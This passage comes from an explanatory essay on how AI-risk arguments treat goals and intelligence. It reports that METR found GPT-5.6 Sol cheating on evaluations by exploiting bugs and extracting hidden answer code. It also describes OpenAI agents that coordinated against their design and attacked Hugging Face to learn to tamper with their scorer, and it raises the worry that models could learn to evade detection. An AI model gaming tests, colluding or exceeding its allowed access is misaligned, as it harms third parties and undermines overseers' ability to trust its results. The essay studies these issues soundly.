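To predict how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. For the first task, each simulation took the blocks' true heights and added errors of the size the model had made when its only job was to estimate heights. It then picked the two blocks that were tallest by these estimates. The simulations for the other tasks combined several such abilities.

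They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the information-gathering and combined tasks their scores were too close to 1 for the testers to be sure they fell short. Several models made full use of their ability on the cognitive-effort task.

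The clearest shortfall was that every model measured less in the larger tasks. A single measurement of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about a centimetre, and averaging four measurements halves the error. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It didn't take any more, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

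The plan-and-execute task shows most clearly that goal-directedness differs from performance. No model did this task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had lower goal-directedness because they could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others on the larger task.

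Models might also do worse on larger tasks because they handle long texts badly. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so the length of the text was not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. But the encouraged model still fell well short of what its measured ability allowed.

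The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task, so it cannot show how much ability remains hidden. If a model made little effort on both, the method would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. For example, if the able person who hands in a blank sheet also left every practice question blank, the testers would find no ability that she was failing to use.

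The experiment also measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with taking careful measurements. A model that seems to pursue the prompted goal weakly may therefore be pursuing a different one. They also tried reasoning models, but left them out because these often invented the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

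### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model can also miss its goal because it misunderstands its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal workings outside researchers can examine. The model had to reach a target square on a grid it could see in full. The researchers trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. This network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its target near their true positions.

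On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the target. The percentage may overstate this, because with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Changing the internal activity at a single layer also had no effect on the model's choices, so the researchers had not established that the model uses the map they reconstructed.

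In the same experiment, when the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, even though the key was not the goal. Three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training had given the model a tendency that competed with the goal in the prompt.

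### When the score depends on the goal

Everitt and colleagues set the goal themselves and tested how fully the models pursued it. A test of ability is harder to interpret when the model may be pursuing a goal the testers didn't intend. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

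GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate varied enormously with the treatment of such attempts:

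| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest of these figures is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals.

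A model that cheats its way to a passing score succeeds if the goal is the score, but fails if the goal is to solve the problem as intended. Legg and Hutter's formula would count the cheat as a success wherever the environment rewarded it. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the problem honestly if it had tried. Excluding such attempts doesn't help much either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. None of these methods measures what the model could have done if it had pursued the intended goal throughout.

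### The Hugging Face incident

A group of OpenAI agents that got out of control in July 2026 also seems to have been mainly concerned with passing a test. OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Because of a mistake, many of the agents' tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

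According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, agents most often wrote in their reasoning that they joined the attack to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other stated aims were to get solutions to particular tasks or access to resources that the group could share. An internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent.

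It is harder to say whose success the agents were pursuing. Some risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the others. This behavior would be unexpected if each agent wanted only its own passing score. It fits better with the pursuit of a shared project, though some of the agents that took such risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose.

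The evidence is limited because the investigators examined about 1,300 records of individual runs, nearly all from a single week, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyse them. An agent's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of what produced its behaviour.

### Goals that last from task to task

The models that Everitt and colleagues tested ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also had the models build a tower that collapsed partway through, and the models' tendency to start again mostly followed the same order, except among the Gemini models. This is evidence of a fairly stable trait, but one that resembles diligence more than a goal. A conscientious worker may take equal care over accounts and gardening without pursuing the same goal in both.

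The cheating is closer to evidence of a goal that lasts from task to task, because GPT-5.6 Sol looked for ways around the test in tasks with different content. The model may seek high scores wherever it can get them, or it may have learned to use scoring flaws as another way to finish a test, without pursuing scores elsewhere. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which suggests that the behaviour depends at least partly on the situation.

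The two explanations make different predictions about work that nobody scores. A model that sought scores everywhere might look for a hidden scorer or neglect the work, while a model with only a habit of gaming tests would work normally. The time-horizon results and the Hugging Face incident cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both come from scored tasks. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure. A supposed goal may predict behaviour well in the situations used to measure it but fail in new ones, whereas a true goal should keep predicting behaviour.

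However, a system can have goals even if they change. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device if the agent hypothesis allowed only one goal, but like an agent if the hypothesis allowed occasional switches. Similarly, a language model could strongly pursue a different goal in each conversation but have no goal that lasts beyond a single conversation.

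Better behaviour in later models would not show whether they hold lasting goals. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outside testers cannot rule this out with the usual pre-release tests, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

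## How arguments for AI risk took up the goal-achievement definition

Whether AI systems hold lasting goals matters most to the argument that a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than people, would endanger humanity. That argument began with the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition did not mention goals. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

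An intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines, but they need not want to improve. Engineers could ask a machine for a better design, build it, and ask the new machine to do the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a system gains by using its improved thinking to improve itself again. If each improvement makes possible another half its size, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement, but there is no such limit if each makes possible another just as large.

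Good treated control as a separate matter from intelligence. In a passage quoted by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, he called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His definition doesn't imply that the machine would or wouldn't be docile. He gave no reason in that passage why it might not be, but later writers used the goal-achievement definition to provide one.

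In his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence" (2008), Legg argued that a superintelligent machine would by definition be able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments, and that this would bring it close to absolute power.

### Optimization power in bits

In the same year, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) proposed measuring a mind, or any process that resembles one, by how small a target it can hit. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by the process's preferences and counts those at least as good as the actual one. Then

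optimization power = log<sub>2</sub> (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits, and one in the best millionth scores about 20 bits.

Suppose ten lamps can each be on or off, which gives 1,024 arrangements, and a machine's goal is to have as many on as possible. If it turns on all ten, it scores 10 bits. If it leaves one off, 11 arrangements are at least as good as the result, so it scores about 6.5 bits. But if its goal were to have as many lamps off as possible, ten lit lamps would be the worst outcome and it would score 0 bits.

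The same result can therefore get the highest score or the lowest, depending on which preferences the observer attributes to the machine. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested attributing preferences only when doing so shortens the description of what a system does, a test similar to Dennett's.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he distinguished from optimization power alone. "Efficient" means that a system gets less credit if it uses more time, computing power or other resources, and "cross-domain" means that it must succeed in many areas. He considered evolution stupid by this standard because it used so much time and so many resources, even though it produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot do.

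Legg objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a small target may be easy to hit. For example, the highest point of an enormous landscape is easy to find if every slope leads up to it. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a similar example. If the task is to output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same, only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings of that length would play as a pleasant song, so writing one scores fewer bits, although it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already thought of the short program. He distinguished the difficulty of a task from the power a system exerts on it.

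One commenter imagined an AI that only wants a particular coin not to land heads. It would score about one bit at most, even if it vaporised the coin and then built a vast structure around a star to check that the coin was gone. The measure reflects how well the AI gets what it wants but not what it does to everything else, which is where the danger to people would lie. Another commenter pointed out that a brilliant machine with no means of affecting the world would score zero. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this measure does not include unused ability.

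Yudkowsky still held that the idea of a "powerful optimization process" is necessary and sufficient for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argued that if a machine's actions kill everyone, it is no comfort that it was "not really intelligent". This is a good answer to people who object to the word "intelligence". But an optimization process has preferences by definition, so starting from this idea assumes that the dangerous machine has them. It is also doubtful that the idea is necessary. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that AI far below superintelligence can disrupt people's ability to set and reach their own goals without gaining control of anything itself.

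### From "goals" to "its preferences"

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopted Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition and called it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. They added that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and cited chess programs as evidence. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) interpreted the same definition as a measure of an agent's power "to optimize the world according to its preferences".

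MIRI's paraphrase changes the definition in two ways. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the tasks come from the environments, whereas in MIRI's version the preferences belong to the agent. MIRI also replaces "a wide range of environments" with "the world". The original sentence describes an agent that can do well in many settings, while the paraphrase describes one with plans for the world as a whole. MIRI says it likes the definition because it concerns performance that people can measure from outside, but that reason requires neither change. In a footnote to the same post, MIRI stays closer to the original, suggesting that a test could use a standard range of possible preferences. A tester would then choose the goals, and the score would not depend on whether the system had any of its own.

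The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined intelligence more cautiously. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), as Müller and Cannon quote it, he took intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or the ability to find effective ways to reach an end. A system can have this capacity without using it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to Good's definition, and neither mentions goals.

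In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell judged an entity's intelligence by how likely its actions are to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. By this definition, an able person who hands in a blank test because she would rather be outdoors is acting intelligently. Russell also described a "standard model" for machines, in which people build optimising machines, give them objectives and set them going. He criticised this model for much the same reason as Wiener, and compared its users to King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. Russell's definition fits these machines because the objectives their makers gave them count as what they "want", but it leaves open whether every capable machine works this way.

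### The argument and its unstated premise

With the goal-achievement definition in place, the argument for catastrophic risk runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine would be far better than people at achieving goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent seeks for its own sake.
3. Most final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.
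4. Therefore, unless its makers give it the right goal, a superintelligent machine will by default compete with people for these means and win.

Bostrom called the second premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two axes at right angles on a graph. His examples of possible final goals include counting grains of sand and maximising the number of paperclips.

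The third premise is instrumental convergence, which Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces to Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. In one of Omohundro's examples, a computer told to maximise its chess performance works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival. Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Yudkowsky pointed out that the means to a goal can be recognisable even when the goal is unknown. Someone who found flexible superconducting cables in alien machinery could tell that they were excellent for carrying electricity without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

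The orthogonality thesis claims only that such combinations are possible. To conclude that danger is the default, one also has to show that developers are unlikely to succeed in choosing the machine's goal. Supporters of the argument usually defend this claim openly, as Russell does with Midas. They less often state another premise that the argument needs:

- The machine has a final goal about the state of the world, keeps it long enough for survival and resources to be useful, and uses its abilities to pursue it.

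Each part of this premise matters to the argument. Müller and Cannon ask why AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go better than any person, is not an existential risk. One answer is that its goal concerns only the board, and it has no information about electricity supplies. The duration of the goal matters too, because seizing a power station next week would not help a system whose only goal is to finish a railway timetable within a minute. A system may also be able to explain in detail how to seize a power station without ever trying to do so.

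The premise that a machine will have goals does not follow from the goal-achievement definition, which implies only that a more intelligent machine is more likely to reach a goal if it has one. In Legg and Hutter's formula, every environment gives rewards, so an agent's score does not show what it would do in an environment without them. The definition can still make the premise easy to overlook, because anyone told that a machine is superhuman at achieving goals will probably picture it achieving some.

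A machine can do harm without meeting the whole premise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a goal as narrow as passing a test, yet some sought resources, as the third premise predicts. But only a longer-lasting goal would explain why a machine would keep working against people until it had displaced them.

### Orthogonality by definition

If intelligence is the ability to achieve whatever goal a system has, the orthogonality thesis is nearly true by definition, because giving the system a different goal does not change how good it is at pursuing goals. Exceptions include a very simple system, which cannot have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system that wanted to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon think Bostrom wrote "more or less any" goal to allow for paradoxes like the second case.

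If intelligence is independent of goals by definition, that independence gives no information about the machines people will actually build. The training that makes a system highly capable might also tend to give it certain goals, or no lasting goals, and only evidence about training could rule this out.

The definition also makes the first premise harder to establish. A machine that outperforms every mathematician and engineer comes close to being ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Great intelligence in MIRI's sense also requires evidence that the machine changes the world to suit its own preferences. Anyone who infers great intelligence in MIRI's sense from the machine's performance alone has assumed the unstated premise.

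Unlike their verbal definition, Legg and Hutter's formula fits the orthogonality thesis badly. It scores every agent by reward, so agents with some goals cannot get the highest scores. The thesis requires a definition that judges each agent by its own goal, or one that measures a capacity independent of the goal.

### Müller and Cannon's two notions

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise relies on the intelligence explosion and uses what they call general intelligence, which is human intelligence to a greater degree. The second uses instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. An argument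 whose central term changes meaning between premises is invalid, even if both premises are true.

They then try to repair the argument by using one notion of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to maximise paperclips, for example, could come to see that this was a bizarre way to spend a life. A machine that far exceeds people in every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

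If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A superhuman Go program can be purely instrumental, but it is harmless because it never considers anything beyond the board. It would have to take a wider view to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved program, AlphaGo+++, that realises it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why such a program could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Supporters of the argument seem to allow the first kind of thought but not the second, a distinction Müller and Cannon call arbitrary.

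But the two kinds of thought differ in principle. Robbing a bank is a new means to the same end, whereas to think that winning matters less than something else is to question the end itself. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples shows this. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view than the soldier, but in the example she never asks whether the war is worth winning. A machine could think as broadly as she does and still pursue a single goal.

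### Whether a machine would change its goal

Häggström, a mathematician, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, because he cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. For example, a paperclip maximiser might consider whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its goal would still be to make paperclips, so it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and would usually keep the one it has.

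There are exceptions, and in one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because this leads to more paperclips. It can therefore revise a final goal, but only for reasons based on its old goal.

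Häggström also responds to the charge of arbitrariness. A machine may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true, and intelligence helps it reject false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. It is then false that killing everyone has negative utility even if the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent machine will be more certain to reject that claim. This response works if "negative utility" refers to the machine's own goal, but Müller and Cannon presumably meant it in a moral sense.

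Häggström shows that a machine able to reflect on its goal would not necessarily change it for the better, but he is less convincing when he argues that it would keep the goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier aim. Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips would never have been its real goal, which means that no change of mind could count as evidence against him. He later acknowledged that his reasoning was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also doubts whether people have final goals at all. If people can be intelligent without one, a machine might be too, and the argument that it would protect its final goal would not apply.

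### If there are moral truths

Häggström thinks the circularity matters most if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. For realism to make a superintelligent machine behave well, the machine would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them would have to motivate it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims.

Even if all three hold, people might not be safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. A machine that acted on this would have reason to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggested that people could keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies.

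Häggström argues that uncertainty about the three claims lowers the risk without removing it. If someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that all three hold and would make a machine safe, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe otherwise, the overall risk is 14 per cent. The reasoning is sound, but it relies on other premises to establish that there is a risk in the first place. Häggström's own estimate of about 10 per cent over the next hundred years rests on a book-length case he makes elsewhere.

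Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström picturing a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path can end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but it always ends at the same point if every intelligent machine accepts a single moral truth. Between these views, there could be several possible end points, and developers would then need to start the machine near a good one. This picture allows for machines that revise their goals, which Häggström's main reply mostly excludes.

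### Keeping one notion of intelligence

A better reply to Müller and Cannon is to use general intelligence in both premises and accept that the orthogonality thesis then needs an argument. A machine could surpass people in every domain, including moral reasoning, and still not care about morality. A con artist may understand his victims' moral feelings better than they do and use this to rob them. This example makes it hard to maintain that skill at moral reasoning guarantees good behaviour, though it does not prove that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

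Müller and Cannon consider a similar repair, which assumes that a machine sees what is right but has no motivation to do it. They object that this assumption would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The first objection is fair, and the trickster example is only the beginning of a defence. The second is not a serious problem, because an argument is better if it reaches the same conclusion without a disputed premise.

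This reply removes the ambiguity but does not supply the unstated premise. Müller and Cannon themselves ask whether a superintelligent machine might have no motivation at all, and whether it would then be an existential risk. Häggström's example of a paperclip maximiser cannot settle that question, because the maximiser has a final goal from the start.

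## Whether very capable systems must have goals of their own

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed building machines with great ability and no motivation. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent with goals and gave hardly any argument for this.

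Karnofsky traced the assumption to a definition. People had often referred him to a 2008 paper by Omohundro as showing that an AGI would probably have certain goals. But that paper counts a system as an artificial intelligence only if "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so anyone who accepts the definition has already accepted the premise that Karnofsky disputed.

### Tool AI

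His alternative was tool AI, a system that works out answers and shows them to people without acting on them. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that deceiving her would serve.

In this account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it along with its likely effects and the main alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

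Karnofsky had heard several objections in conversation. One was that a tool might have to act to gather data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and advise its users on what else to collect. Another was that an AGI would have to rewrite its own code, which would turn it into an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement, then stop and yield a better tool.

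Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because very few of the possible answers are good. In his reply to the tool proposal, he used the Rubik's Cube to show how much thinking an answer can take. Researchers needed decades to find a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that improved on their work would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it could not just score a list of ready-made options.

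He also thought reporting was harder than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not be able to check the claim. Its designers might therefore make it choose whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs. The tool would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person, which is a way of acting on the world. A similar problem arises if designers reward a system when its predictions come true. It might do well by telling depositors that their bank will fail by Friday, because the warning could cause the failure.

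Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that a tool would need as much care in its design as an agent, but they do not show that the tool would have a lasting goal. A program that searches for a short solution to a puzzle has a target while it runs, but it can stop when it finds a solution, and finding one does not give it a reason to protect its power supply.

Yudkowsky argued more successfully against the claim that software normally works as a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

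### Whether agents will displace tools

A tool might advise people to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan for using its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. The owner might well take this advice. The title is an exaggeration, since a system can recommend this plan without wanting it.

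Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons to expect agent AIs to outcompete tool AIs. The first is economic. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the speed of the whole process. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

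The second reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Acting can help a system learn because it can run the most informative experiment next, or spend more computation on the hardest parts of a problem.

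This argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to find either one by training, and the best agent may be harder to find. Gwern also defines action very broadly, so that it includes a translation network giving some words in a sentence more weight than others. A network can do this without keeping any aim after it finishes the sentence. The argument therefore gives a good reason for intelligent systems to control their own computation, but a much weaker one for them to have goals about the world.

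Language models support the economic argument better than the one about intelligence. They gained much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text, without choosing what to read or running experiments. Companies turned them into agents anyway, because users want agents and building them makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". The page also claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. That may be true of some kinds of training, but most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not make full use of their abilities.

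### General ability as a set of services

Both sides of the tool debate pictured a single, very capable machine. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general ability could instead come from many systems that each provide a service. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he had noted that people who say "AGI" mean an AGI agent, and he called his alternative "comprehensive AI services" to avoid that implication. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* explains that an AI service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time.

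Services could include translation, engineering design and the development of new services. A collection with this last service could keep adding services until it covered nearly any task. It could also speed up AI research, and so produce something like Good's intelligence explosion, without any system modifying itself.

Drexler thought people picture a single rational agent because they model intelligence on living things. An animal has to exist continuously, learn mostly from its own experience and act in the world to survive. All of this is optional for software. Developers can train a program on data from thousands of cars, start it when a driver needs it and shut it down at the end of the journey.

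He also used the orthogonality thesis to argue against the usual conclusion, because the thesis allows a superintelligent system to have a goal as limited as translating one page by noon. Many capable systems also do not necessarily form a single agent. For example, one service can propose a plan while a competitor looks for flaws in it, and a client can consult either of them.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services could probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that services could stay both limited and competitive, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

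He gave three reasons. First, many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how to split that between services. Second, different tasks draw on the same mental abilities, so one system that has them all may be more efficient. Third, companies will want to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on how another carries it out, the company no longer needs her. It might then combine the services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

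Language models support parts of both views. The same model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so general ability did not have to come from a collection of specialists. Ngo was closer to the truth on this point. But the model can also handle each job as a limited task that ends when it delivers the result. This supports Drexler, because the model's breadth did not require a single goal covering every job.

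Drexler wrote that harmful agents could emerge unintentionally from systems of services, and he called this a real concern. The Hugging Face incident fits his description because OpenAI had meant the agents involved to work separately.

### The argument from coherence

Economic pressure might lead people to build agents, but that would not make agency a necessary part of intelligence. Coherence arguments are meant to show something closer to necessity. According to these arguments, a system whose choices are inconsistent will end up worse off by its own standards.

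Suppose a travel program holds a ticket to Lima. It prefers Oslo to Lima, Rome to Oslo, and Lima to Rome, and will pay 5 dollars to exchange a ticket for one it prefers. A dealer can exchange its Lima ticket for one to Oslo, then Oslo for Rome, then Rome for Lima, charging 5 dollars each time. The program ends up with its original ticket and 15 dollars less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

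No set of numbers can represent the program's preferences, because Oslo would need a higher number than Lima, Rome a higher one than Oslo, and Lima a higher one than Rome. A program that gave each city a fixed number and always chose the city with the highest number would be safe from this dealer.

Coherence theorems extend the idea to choices that involve chance. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* explains that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) reconstructs the argument people drew from such theorems, which is that advanced AI will tend to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards, so it will tend to maximise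 expected utility and therefore be goal-directed.

Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to every other possible history, but nobody would expect it to seize resources such as a power station. Drexler similarly noted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold for a system that never acts, one that values all outcomes equally, and one that acts only once.

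The objection applies even to the travel program. If the program values the exchanges themselves, it got what it paid for. An observer can call it exploited only by assuming that it cares about its money and its final destination, so the theorem cannot establish that a system cares about such outcomes.

Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that the objection is technically sound but misses that a system will seem goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is useful. A utility function that lists a robot's every twitch is no shorter than a record of its movements, so it doesn't help predict them. This test of predictive usefulness is close to Dennett's, and the coherence theorems do not show that every capable system would pass it.

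Grace defended a weaker conclusion, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force might act on the travel program through its developers, who would probably correct its preferences once they saw the losses. The corrected program would then seek its favourite destination more consistently.

The argument therefore supports a conditional conclusion, that a system will probably come to pursue outcomes in the world more consistently if it already has preferences about them and something corrects it when it wastes resources. Correction would not have this effect on a translation program with no such preferences, however well it translated. Whether developers' training methods produce preferences about outcomes is an empirical question. Training that rewards a model whenever its code passes a test, whatever steps it took, seems more likely to produce them than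 training on text prediction.

### Agency as a separate premise

Some later arguments for AI risk no longer relied on the definition of intelligence to supply the goals. Ngo's "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020), which contains his reworded version of Legg and Hutter's definition, discusses goals separately and lists six components of goal-directedness:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it.
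- **Planning:** it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it changes its plans when circumstances change.

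A system can have each of these to a different degree. A program that designs railway timetables may compare thousands of plans by their outcomes but have no self-awareness and consider nothing beyond the railway. Someone can therefore accept that machines will become far more capable than people and still deny that those machines will have, for example, large-scale goals.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021). His argument concerns systems with three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best people at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Agentic planning means that they use models of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent what gaining or keeping power would achieve.

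Carlsmith did not estimate agentic planning and strategic awareness separately, but included both in the kind of system that his first two premises describe. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
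| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
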